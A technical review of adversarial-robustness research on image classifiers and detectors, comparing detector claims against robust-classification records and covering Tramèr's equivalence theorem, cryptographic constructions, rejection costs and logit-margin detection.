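Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey, so some claims that looked like breakthroughs then may not now. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on the RobustBench leaderboard dated from 2024. Several better results appear in papers instead. All figures below are for AutoAttack.

Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on a mix of real and computer-generated images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) reached 72.03% at 8/255 and 91.74% at 2/255 in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They used 50 million generated images and also trained the classifier to imitate the image generator's internal features.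 The highest figure Bunzel lists for L2 changes of 0.5 is 87.28%.

On ImageNet, the best leaderboard result at 4/255 is 62.12%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% with a billion-parameter network trained on more than a billion web images. They reduced the computation needed by training mostly on small images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks.

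Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so we can settle several comparisons even when the record is for a different budget. For example, a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255 would also have at least 81% at 8/255, and no known classifier does.

| Detector | What a classifier would need | Best relevant result | Claim still above the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu, CIFAR-10 | 96% at 2/255 | 91.74% at 2/255 | Yes |
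| Lee and colleagues | 81% at 10/255 | 74.97% at 8/255 | Yes |
| Yin and colleagues | 90% at L2 0.85 | 87.28% at L2 0.5 | Yes |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | 76% at 5/255 | 71.0% at 4/255 | Yes |
| Ma and Liu, ImageNet | 68% at 1/255 | 71.0% at 4/255 | No |

Ma and Liu's CIFAR-10 claim remains the most striking. The claimed 96% under attack is higher than the clean accuracy of the networks of Wu and colleagues (95.76%) and Huang and colleagues (95.13%). Another CIFAR-10 detector in the survey, with an implied claim of 80% at 26/255, also stays above the record.

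The best classifiers can now match Ma and Liu's ImageNet claim. The theorem's classifier needs no more training data than the detector, so a match that relied on a billion extra images would be an odd reason to dismiss a surprising claim, but the extra data are probably not needed here. The leaderboard's best ImageNet network has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255. If its accuracy falls evenly in between, it has about 75% at 1/255, well above the 68% needed to match the claim.

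Feature squeezing's claim also probably no longer requires a classifier more robust than existing ones. It requires 67% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.5. One of the ImageNet networks of Huang and colleagues has 76.86% clean accuracy and 55.81% at distance 2. From these figures, the same rough calculation gives about 72% at 0.5. The detector of Yu and colleagues requires only 7% at 13/255, two points more than the classifier in the survey achieves, and newer networks may well reach that.

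The records are not enough to confirm or rule out the CIFAR-10 claims at large L2 distances. The detector with the survey's third-largest L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 2.7, implies a robust accuracy of 43% against a benchmark of 36%, and modern training could plausibly have closed that gap. Closing the gaps for Miller and colleagues' detector (75% against 30%) and Raghuram and colleagues' (56% against 10%) would take far larger improvements. None of the newer results concern MNIST.

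For a new CIFAR-10 detector tested at 8/255, the relevant benchmark is robust accuracy at 4/255, which can be estimated from the network of Huang and colleagues. That network loses about 1.7 percentage points of accuracy per 1/255 up to 2/255, and about 3.3 points per 1/255 between 2/255 and 8/255. If the losses grow steadily with the perturbation budget, its accuracy at 4/255 is between 85% and 88%, compared with 79% in Tramèr's survey. Tramèr's hypothetical claim of 90% would still be a record.

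All these records come from fast classifiers. Huang and colleagues explain that the RobustBench leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation on each new image, because adaptive attacks often break them. The theorem's classifier searches around every rejected image, so RobustBench would exclude it.

### Two recent detectors

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report error rates for their verifier-based detector that can be used in this check. On CIFAR-10, the FPR is 5%, the FNR against attacks aimed at the detector is 61%, and the clean error is 7%. These add up to 73%, so the implied robust accuracy with detection is at least 27%. At an FPR of 1%, this lower bound falls to 14%.

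Both figures pass easily. Classifiers already reach about 75% at 8/255, so a claim of 27% would be unremarkable for any L∞ budget up to 16/255. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked their own detector and reported that it missed most of the attacks. That report, rather than the passing result, makes the 27% claim more believable than most of the figures in the survey.

The headline results in *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) are harder to convert. The detector computes 51 statistics from the image alone, such as the share of fine detail and the density of edges, and a small classifier uses them to label the image as adversarial or not. The paper cites Tramèr's point that detection is about as hard as robust classification. Detection accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75% when the training and test attacks were the same, and 86.17% to 99.6% when they differed.

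Detection accuracy combines the FPR and the FNR in proportions that depend on the test set. If a share π of the test images is adversarial, then

$$1 - \text{accuracy} = \pi \cdot \text{FNR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, an accuracy of 97.8% means the FPR and FNR add up to 4.4%. If only one image in ten were adversarial, the same accuracy could come from a detector that never gives a false alarm but misses 22% of attacks.

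The bound also needs the classifier's clean error, but FeatureLens doesn't use the classifier's output. It can therefore protect any classifier, and the implied claim depends on which one is chosen. For a balanced test set and a CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean error of 5%, a detection accuracy of 97.8% implies at least 90.6% robust accuracy with detection. At a budget of 8/255, that would be above the estimated benchmark of 85% to 88%. A detection accuracy of 86.17%, the lowest result on unfamiliar attacks, implies only 67% and would pass. The detector would therefore pass the check only on the test where it did worse.

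## Limits of the equivalence between detection and classification

If no known classifier matches a detector's robustness at half the perturbation budget, the theorem alone does not justify dismissing the detector. The classifier that the theorem implies requires an enormous search. If such a search makes robust classification far easier, the detector's claim could be true without being a breakthrough.

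### Whether more computation would help

Tramèr suspects that the bottleneck is data, not computation. He adds that the theorem's classifier can use unlimited computation only after training, to classify a new image. Unlimited computation during training would presumably help more, since a defender could then train exponentially large networks or try every architecture.

The amount of computation available does matter greatly on some artificial tasks. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee et al., 2018) builds one from a pseudorandom generator, a fast procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. One class is random strings of $n$ bits, and the other is the generator's outputs from seeds of $n/2$ bits. No fast classifier can do noticeably better than guessing, but a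 slow one can almost always tell the classes apart by trying every seed.

The slow classifier is also robust, because the generator's outputs are sparse. With $n = 100$ there are $2^{50}$ seeds and $2^{100}$ strings, and at least 98% of all strings are more than 10 bit flips away from every output. A classifier that labels a string "generator" whenever it is within 5 flips of an output is therefore right on all the outputs and on at least 98% of random strings, even after an attacker flips any 5 bits.

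The second version is the hard-to-learn task mentioned earlier, in which a secret key makes fast classification possible. An added coordinate reveals the label, which makes clean inputs easy to classify until an attacker overwrites it. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, 2019) point out that the fast classifier for this task tolerates only a constant number of changed bits, because it has to try every set of bits the attacker might have changed. They use error-correcting codes to build tasks without this weakness.

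Fast detectors also fail on Bubeck and colleagues' second task. Once the attacker has overwritten the coordinate that reveals the class, a fast detector cannot distinguish the generator's output from a clean random string, so it cannot reject one and accept the other. A computational gap between detection and classification would require a task where robust detection is fast but robust classification is slow.

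Coding theory gives an example of a task where detection is easy but robust classification is believed to be hard. In a linear code, the codewords are the strings that pass a fixed set of parity checks, each of which requires the sum of certain bits to be even. Suppose every clean input is a codeword of a randomly chosen linear code, and its label is the first bit of the encoded message. A detector can quickly run the parity checks, reject any string that fails, and read the label off any string that passes. A classifier has to recover the message from a damaged codeword, and cryptographers believe that no fast algorithm can do this for random codes. If they are right, an excellent detector for this task would not be surprising, even though no practical classifier could match it at half the perturbation budget. Degwekar and colleagues base some of their tasks on the same decoding problem.

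Photographs are probably not like random codewords. Tramèr notes that people easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so some efficient process must exist for doing it. Degwekar and colleagues prove that any task with a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn would yield a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert and is a basic ingredient of cryptography. They would be very surprised if natural images yielded such a function, and suggest that researchers may not have found the right learning algorithm yet.

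Neither argument settles the question for a benchmark such as CIFAR-10. A person has seen far more than the 50,000 images in its training set, so human vision does not show that a fast classifier could do as well with the same data. Degwekar and colleagues also warn that their categories are coarse, because the categories separate only polynomial from longer running times and high accuracy from failure. No proof or experiment described here addresses the finer differences at issue in the doubtful detector claims, such as whether an enormous search could raise robust accuracy from 79% to 90% with no new data.

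### Attackers with limited computation

The theorem also assumes the attacker has unlimited computation, since a detector counts as robust only if no successful attack exists. In practice, an attacker has to find one. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures to show that the difference between whether an attack exists and whether an attacker can find it can be large. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key.

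In the simplest version of their construction, every clean input comes with a valid signature. The detector rejects any input whose signature does not match and passes the rest to an ordinary, fragile classifier. An attacker who alters an input needs a new signature for it, and forging one is computationally infeasible.

This version requires the detector to know the public key in advance. The full construction avoids that by attaching a fresh public key to every input, but then an attacker could substitute their own key. Garg and colleagues therefore encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing it would take more changes than the attacker is allowed to make. Against attackers limited to polynomial time, the detector's error rate is essentially the same as on clean inputs. An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature and succeed as often as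 against the fragile classifier.

This detector is not robust by Tramèr's definition, because the forged inputs exist, so the theorem does not turn it into a robust classifier. Running the search anyway could turn up a forged input that the detector accepts with the wrong label, and nothing would distinguish that input from the original. A detector can therefore be secure in practice without implying a robust classifier.

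The effect can also occur without rejection. For another constructed task, Garg and colleagues give a classifier that must always choose one of two labels. Fast attackers almost never fool it, but attackers with unlimited computation fool it about half the time.

Ordinary photographs carry no signatures, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for image classification. The logit tests described earlier had no such protection, since gradient descent found inputs that evaded them.

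### Patches

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that the attacker can fill with anything, such as a sticker on a road sign. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. Tramèr points out that this measure violates the triangle inequality, on which his proof depends.

Suppose the size of a change is the area of the smallest square that contains it. In a 32-by-32 image, a 5-by-5 patch in the top left corner has size 25, and so does one in the bottom right corner. Together they have size 1,024, far more than the sum of 50, because only a square as large as the whole image contains both. Such a pair can arise with the theorem's classifier, because the attacker adds one patch and the search may add another elsewhere.

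The factor of two can fail badly for patch attacks. Suppose each image is a strip of ten pixels, the only clean image of class A is all black, and the only clean image of class B is black except for one white pixel at each end. A detector that accepts only these two images is robust to any patch of up to nine adjoining pixels, because no such patch covers both ends. But no classifier is robust even to a one-pixel patch, because whitening the left end of A gives the same image as blackening the right end of B, and any label the classifier gives that image is wrong for A or for B.

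The argument does work if the number of patches is doubled instead of their area. A detector that is robust to two patches, placed anywhere, gives a slow classifier that is robust to one patch of the same size. The classifier tries every way of repainting one patch, so it can restore the original image, and no image it tries differs from the original by more than two patches. The converse also holds, using the image with only one of the two patches as the halfway point between the original and the attacked image. However, results for a single patch cannot be checked this way.

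Counting changed pixels wherever they are would instead give a proper distance, which the theorem covers. But an attacker who may change any 25 pixels is much less restricted than one who must keep them together, so a detector designed for patches may not be robust to scattered changes.

### When rejecting an altered input has a cost

Under Tramèr's definition, a detector may reject any altered image without penalty. Chen and colleagues object that this is often unrealistic. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, it may not know what to do and need a person to step in. They therefore assign each rejection a cost between 0 and 1 that depends on $r$, the size of the change, and never rises as the change grows. They use two forms:

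$$\text{step: } \ell(r) = \mathbb{1}\{r \le \alpha_0\varepsilon\} \qquad\qquad \text{ramp: } \ell(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^t$$

With the step loss, rejecting an image incurs the same loss as a wrong label if the image was altered by at most a share $\alpha_0$ of the budget, and no loss if it was altered by more. With the ramp loss and $t = 2$, rejecting an image altered by half the budget incurs a loss of 0.25. For each image, the attacker causes either a wrong label or a rejection, whichever gives the defender the larger loss. The total robust loss is the average of these losses over all images.

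The table gives this loss for three detectors discussed earlier, with L∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They are CCAT, which rejected tiny changes to almost every digit; Chen and colleagues' detector, which uses a PGD search; and the confidence threshold they compared it with.

| Dataset | Detector | Only clean rejections cost | Rejections up to 5% of the budget cost | Ramp, t = 2 |
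|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 0.945 |
| MNIST | Confidence threshold | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.097 |
| MNIST | PGD search | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.133 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD search | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 |

On CIFAR-10, 5% of the budget is only 0.4/255, less than one step of a colour value, yet penalizing rejections of inputs that close to the original raises CCAT's loss to the maximum. The losses of the other two detectors barely change. On MNIST, the ramp reverses the order of those two detectors, where the PGD search rejects many larger changes that its underlying network could have classified correctly.

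Charging for rejections also changes the factor of two. Suppose that a rejection counts as an error up to a share α of the budget and is free beyond it. Setting α to 0 gives robust risk with detection, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary robust risk. Chen and colleagues prove, for two classes, that a classifier can be turned into such a detector with no more errors than the classifier makes at a budget of

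$$\varepsilon' = \max\{(\alpha + \delta)\varepsilon,\ (1 - \delta)\varepsilon\}$$

where δε is the rejection radius. The best choice is $\delta = (1-\alpha)/2$, which makes the two terms equal and gives $\varepsilon' = (1+\alpha)\varepsilon/2$. For a budget of 8/255, with all distances in units of 1/255:

| Rejection counts as an error up to | Best rejection radius | Classifier must be robust at |
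|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 |

Tramèr's construction in the other direction can be adapted to give the same numbers. Suppose a detector correctly labels every image within 4/255 of a photograph, and either correctly labels or rejects every image within 8/255. If an attacker moves the photograph by 6/255, a search within 2/255 of the altered image can reach a point 4/255 from the original, which the detector must accept. The search stays within 8/255 of the original, so any accepted image it finds gets the right label. A classifier that returns this label is therefore robust at 6/255.

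If a detector must not reject slightly altered images, detection is even closer to classification than Tramèr's theorem suggests. A detector that claims to meet this requirement at 8/255 should be compared with classifiers at 6/255, where robust accuracy is lower than at 4/255.

### A game between defender and attacker

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, drop the distance limit and restrict computation and data instead. Everyone can draw labelled examples of the task, though not equally many, and everyone runs in polynomial time. The game has three rounds:

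1. The defender trains a model $f$ and sends it to the attacker, but may keep some information private.
2. The attacker sends back a batch of inputs of any kind.
3. The defender responds to the batch.

In defence by detection, the defender returns a single flag saying whether the batch is suspicious. In defence by mitigation, the defender also supplies fresh answers, which need not come from the model $f$. Both defences must start from an accurate $f$ and rarely flag natural batches. Detection succeeds if, whatever batch a polynomial-time attacker sends, the defender flags it or $f$ is nearly always right on it. Mitigation must meet the same condition, with the fresh answers in place of those from $f$.

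For classification, detectors and mitigators can be converted into each other. To turn a detector into a mitigator, the defender outputs $f$'s answers along with the detector's flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender runs the mitigator, compares its answers with those of $f$, and flags the batch if the mitigator flags it or if the answers differ too often.

Suppose the permitted error is 1%. On natural batches, sampling variation may raise the error of $f$ and of the mitigator to 2% each, so they should disagree on at most 4% of inputs. The defender flags any batch with more disagreement than that. If an attacker sends a batch on which $f$ is wrong more than 7% of the time and the disagreement is still at most 4%, the mitigator must be wrong more than 3% of the time, which its guarantee makes unlikely. The conversion weakens the guarantee by a constant factor, from 1% to 7%,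 but needs no exhaustive search.

| | Tramèr | Gluch and Goldwasser |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the attacker may send | Any within ε of a natural input | Any |
| Attacker's computation | Unlimited | Polynomial time |
| Defender's secrets | None needed | Allowed |
| Computation the conversion adds | A search that may be intractable | One run of the other defence and a comparison |
| Extra training data | None | None |
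| What the conversion loses | Half the budget in one direction, clean accuracy in the other | Constant factors in the error rates |

The second column concerns mitigators, which may still flag the batch, whereas Tramèr's theorem concerns classifiers that must always answer. Because a mitigator can flag, turning a detector into one takes no work. The result is not a faster version of Tramèr's theorem, because it does not give a fast way to turn a detector into a classifier that always answers.

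### A task where only mitigation works

Comparing answers works only when each input has one correct answer, because then any disagreement means at least one answer is wrong. In a generative task, an input can have many valid answers. Two good models will usually give different ones, so a detector that flagged disagreements would flag nearly every input. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

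An input has level $k$ if it contains a short proof that $k$ different signatures of a fixed message exist. A valid answer is another such string of level at least $k + \lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$. Signatures come only from examples of the task, so answering inputs of level $k$ takes on the order of $k$ examples. High levels are rare among natural inputs, and half of the natural inputs are encrypted, which hides their level.

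To beat a detector, the attacker starts with an easy input and feeds each of $f$'s answers back to it as the next input. The level rises every time:

$$1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4 \to 6 \to 8 \to 10 \to 13 \to \dots \to 97 \to 106$$

If $f$ can handle levels up to 100 and always gives the lowest valid answer, 22 answers produce an input that is too hard for it. The attacker then encrypts this input. The detector cannot see its level, so it cannot flag the input without also flagging natural encrypted ones. (The attacker also has to make sure that $f$ fails on the encrypted version, so Gluch and Goldwasser use an encryption scheme that allows partial decryption.)

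A mitigator can answer the hard input without recognising it. It draws fresh examples that the attacker never sees, and the extra signatures let it answer inputs slightly above the highest level that anyone could extract from $f$. It can do this on encrypted inputs without decrypting them. If training uses $K$ examples, the mitigator needs only on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ more, and it withstands attackers whose number of examples grows more slowly than $K$. Detection fails even if the detector draws polynomially many examples and the attacker draws only a constant number.

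The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist:

- **Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption**, which allows computation on encrypted data and ties decryption keys to identities.
- **Publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs**, short proofs that anyone can check and that reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement.
- **Strongly unforgeable signatures**, for which nobody without the private key can produce a new signature, even for a message that already has one.

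Gluch and Goldwasser had language models in mind, where a prompt has many acceptable answers and the counterpart of an adversarial example is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. Their task looks nothing like language, so their result shows that detection and mitigation are not always equivalent in generation, but it doesn't show that the equivalence fails for any existing model.

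The follow-up by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss constructs a second generative task, where the limited resource is computing time. The defender trains using a computation of size $S$ and, after seeing the attacker's input, needs only about $\sqrt{S}$ more steps to answer it. A detector must fix its model's answers before it sees that input, and it fails. For classification tasks, they show that comparing answers again turns the defence that computes after seeing the input into a detector, so this gap cannot arise in classification.

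## Rejecting low-margin inputs on adversarially trained classifiers

Tramèr's detector rejects every input that lies too close to a decision boundary, but measuring that distance, the input margin, takes an intractable search. Computing the logit margin takes only one run of the classifier. On ordinary networks, the logit margin is a poor proxy for the input margin because the logits change too steeply and too unevenly. On most adversarially trained networks, the logit margin of a natural image is a good guide to its input margin, which suggests a more efficient detector that rejects inputs with low logit margins. However, this relationship may not hold for the inputs an attacker submits, which are not natural images.

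### How adversarial training changes the logits

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The ordinary networks classified 94.5% of clean images and no attacked images correctly, while the adversarially trained ones classified 74.0% of clean images and 41.5% of attacked images correctly. Adversarial training lowered the largest logit on average and also lowered the logit margins, which clustered near zero and rarely exceeded 5. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, similarly found that adversarially trained models were less confident, even on clean images.

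A likely reason is that large logits can greatly increase the training loss when some attacks succeed. Suppose that in a two-class problem the correct class's logit leads by 4 on one image and by 2 on another, and that an attack can reduce either lead by 3. In ordinary training, the leads are 4 and 2, the total cross-entropy loss is 0.15, and multiplying all the logits by 10 reduces it almost to zero. In adversarial training, the leads are 1 and −1, the loss is 1.63, and the same multiplication raises it to 10. Consistent with this, Seguin and colleagues found that late in training, when adversarially trained networks typically overfit, the largest logits on the training images rose while those on test images mostly stayed low.

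Images with larger margins were much more likely to survive an attack on the adversarially trained networks, but even the largest margins did not help on the ordinary networks.

Low logits alone do not make a network robust. Seguin and colleagues trained new networks on clean images to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained network, and the new networks reached 30.4% robust accuracy. When the researchers kept the same logit values but assigned them to classes in the order an ordinary network ranked those classes, robust accuracy fell to zero.

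### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs,

$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2)$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the input margin and $d_{\text{out}}$ the logit margin. Choose a budget ε and call an input brittle if its input margin is at most ε. Their theorem states that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some logit-margin threshold separates the brittle inputs in any finite collection from the rest without error.

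If the network is margin-consistent, the logit margin of the brittle input with the largest input margin can serve as the rejection threshold. Every other brittle input has an input margin no larger than this one, so its logit margin is no larger either, and it is rejected. Every input that is not brittle has a larger input margin, so it has a larger logit margin and is accepted.

Suppose the input margin and the logit margin rank two inputs in opposite orders. Input A has an input margin of 3/255 and a logit margin of 2, while input B has an input margin of 6/255 and a logit margin of 1. At ε = 4/255 only A is brittle, but any logit-margin threshold high enough to flag A also flags B.

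(The definition asks for slightly more than the separation needs. Two inputs with equal input margins and different logit margins violate it, yet a threshold can still treat them correctly at every ε, because they are always brittle together. The published proof passes over this case.)

The theorem gives no formula for the threshold, so a defender has to measure some input margins to find it. On CIFAR-10, the threshold that flags 95% of the images brittle at 8/255 ranged from 1.2 to 11.0 across networks.

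### Measurements on 32 networks

No real network is likely to be perfectly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how close 19 robust CIFAR-10 networks and 13 robust CIFAR-100 networks come. They estimated the input margins of all 10,000 test images with the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. To check these estimates, they compared the share of correctly classified images whose estimated margins exceeded 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

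They measured consistency with Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked in the same order} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A correlation of 0.75 means that the logit margin orders 87.5% of pairs correctly. For 30 of the 32 networks, the correlation was between 0.68 and about 0.86. The table shows four of these networks and the two exceptions. The AUROC measures how well the margin separates natural images that are brittle at 8/255 from the rest. The next column gives the share of robust images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the brittle ones.

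| Network | Rank correlation | AUROC | Robust images flagged | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, highest correlation | 0.82 | 0.979 | 13.3% | 80.2% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.954 | 23.2% | 81.9% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-10, most accurate of the 17 consistent networks | 0.74 | 0.968 | 17.6% | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100, best detection | 0.85 | 0.980 | 12.4% | 61.5% | 28.9% |
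| CIFAR-10, Xu, Sun and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.4% | 93.7% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% | 84.4% | 41.4% |

Across the 30 networks, the AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98, but a threshold that caught 95% of brittle images also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust ones. The pattern also held for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against L2 changes (correlations of 0.66 to 0.80) and for five ImageNet networks (0.63 to 0.78). The pattern had no clear connection with robust accuracy.

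Besides rejecting inputs, logit margins can be used to estimate robust accuracy without attacking every test image, which takes a lot of computation. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 images, used them to choose a logit-margin threshold, and counted the correctly classified test images above it. For the consistent networks, the result was close to the robust accuracy that RobustBench lists.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the two margins agree because the earlier layers of these networks roughly preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to a boundary. As this hypothesis predicts, they found that the distance between an image's features and those of its nearest adversarial example correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. The hypothesis may not hold for networks trained long past the point of fitting their training data, because the features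 of each class then tend to collapse towards a single point.

### The two exceptions

Both failing networks came from methods designed to enlarge input margins directly during training. That may be a coincidence, since a network that Ding and colleagues trained with L2 perturbations had a correlation of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.96.

These networks did contain some information about distance. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict input margins from the last hidden layer's features, using 5,000 training images whose margins they had estimated with FAB. They call its output a pseudo-margin.

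| Network | Score | Rank correlation | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% |
| Ding and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.885 | 51.1% |
| Xu, Sun and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.4% |
| Xu, Sun and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.937 | 33.0% |

The pseudo-margin is much better than the logit margin on these two networks but worse on most of the others. It also adds another network for an attacker to fool.

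### A detector without a search

Margin consistency would remove the search from the converse half of Tramèr's theorem. Suppose the classifier correctly labels every input within ε/2 of a natural image $x$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most ε to an image $\hat{x}$ that the classifier mislabels. Then $\hat{x}$ has an input margin of at most ε/2, by the halfway-point argument in the theorem's proof.

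On a perfectly margin-consistent network, the inputs with logit margins at or below a certain threshold are exactly those with input margins up to ε/2. Rejecting these inputs excludes $\hat{x}$, whatever attack produced it, and requires one run of the classifier.

The detector must also reject natural images with equally small margins. For the most accurate consistent network in the table, a perfect threshold at an input margin of 8/255 would protect against changes of up to 16/255, but it would cut clean accuracy from 92.4% to 67.3%. The real threshold lowers clean accuracy further, to about 57% if it flags 17.6% of robust images and misses 5% of brittle ones, and if these rates also apply to the correctly classified images.

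Stopping attacks does not require full consistency, only that no input near a boundary has a large logit margin. On a network with Lipschitz constant $L$, an input within ε/2 of a boundary has a logit margin of at most $L\varepsilon/2$, so a threshold at that value rejects all such inputs. How the margin ranks natural images affects only how many of them the defender rejects. But the Lipschitz bound has to hold around the inputs an attacker would choose, and correlations on test images are weak evidence that it does.

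### Attacked images with large margins

Ngnawé and colleagues did examine the adversarial examples that FAB produced while estimating input margins. On each consistent CIFAR-10 network, the 99th percentile of these examples' logit margins was between 0.01 and 1.64, always below that network's detection threshold. On the network with standard adversarial training, the percentile was 0.06 and the threshold was 11.04. This is weak evidence about security, because FAB, like the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, stops just past the decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues leave specially crafted inputs to future research.

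Chen and colleagues tested this more closely by comparing a confidence threshold with a PGD search on the same adversarially trained network. They set both detectors to reject the same share of correctly classified clean images, 1% on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets. If confidence ranked all inputs by their distance from the decision boundary, and the search were exact, the two detectors would reject almost the same inputs and fail equally often.

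The table shows how often they failed, measured as robust risk with detection. The network was trained against perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

| Dataset | Attack budget | Confidence threshold | PGD search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 100% | 9.6% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 53.9% | 44.2% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 88.2% | 85.3% |
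| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 89.5% | 82.9% |

On MNIST with an attack budget of 0.4, the attacker could always find a wrong answer confident enough to pass the threshold. The search detector looked up to 0.1 away from each input, so in principle no attack could succeed against it on a digit with an input margin above 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, the training budget. The detector's failure rate of 9.6% fits that prediction. The attacks on it also included one that maximises confidence in a wrong class, so for about nine digits in ten, attackers could find an input that was confidently wrong but close to a boundary.

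Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, had found the same sudden failure. With a threshold that rejected at most 1% of correctly classified digits, their adversarially trained network had an error rate of 1.7% for perturbations of size 0.3 and 100% for perturbations of size 0.4. Adversarial training controls the network's outputs only within the training budget, and confidence in a wrong class can rise sharply just beyond it. The detector derived above would have to work in that region to use the full factor of two.

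The mismatch is smaller within the training budget. The gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 suggests that at least 7% of test images have a perturbed version that the classifier mislabels with high confidence and the search would have caught. The comparison is imperfect because the search is harder to attack than a threshold, so some of its advantage may come from attacks that failed to find a solution.

Both experiments used confidence, and the logit margin could behave differently. An input with confidence $p$ has a logit margin of at least $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so an attacked image that reaches 95% confidence has a margin of at least 2.9, which would pass the thresholds of many of the CIFAR-10 networks above. But if natural images have confidences near 100%, their margins may be far larger than those of the attacked images, and a margin threshold could then detect attacks that a confidence threshold misses.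 A direct test would be to attack the networks of Ngnawé and colleagues by maximising the wrong class's logit margin.

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) studies a related attack, using PGD to push the confidence of 23 RobustBench networks up or down. It concludes that adversarially trained networks resist this attack. An attacker facing a margin threshold has a different aim, which is to produce a wrong label and a large margin at the same time.

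### Training for low confidence under attack

If high confidence on attacked images is the problem, a defender can train against it. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), the method of Stutz and colleagues, teaches the network to become less certain as an image moves away from the original. The attack used in training looks for the change δ that gives a wrong class the highest confidence. The network then learns to output a mixture of the correct label and a uniform distribution, in which the correct label has weight

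$$\lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

With ten classes, a change of a tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35 and a target probability of 41% for the correct class. At half the budget, the target is 10.1%, barely more than a uniform guess. CCAT is therefore trained to have low confidence on slightly changed inputs, which explains why it rejected tiny changes to almost every digit in the tests described earlier.

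CCAT is meant to make low confidence carry over to image changes the network never saw in training. The table compares it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with both networks trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Both reject inputs whose confidence falls below a threshold, set to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. Each entry is the error rate among images with at least one version that the attacker can get past the threshold.

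| Attack | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1, 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% |

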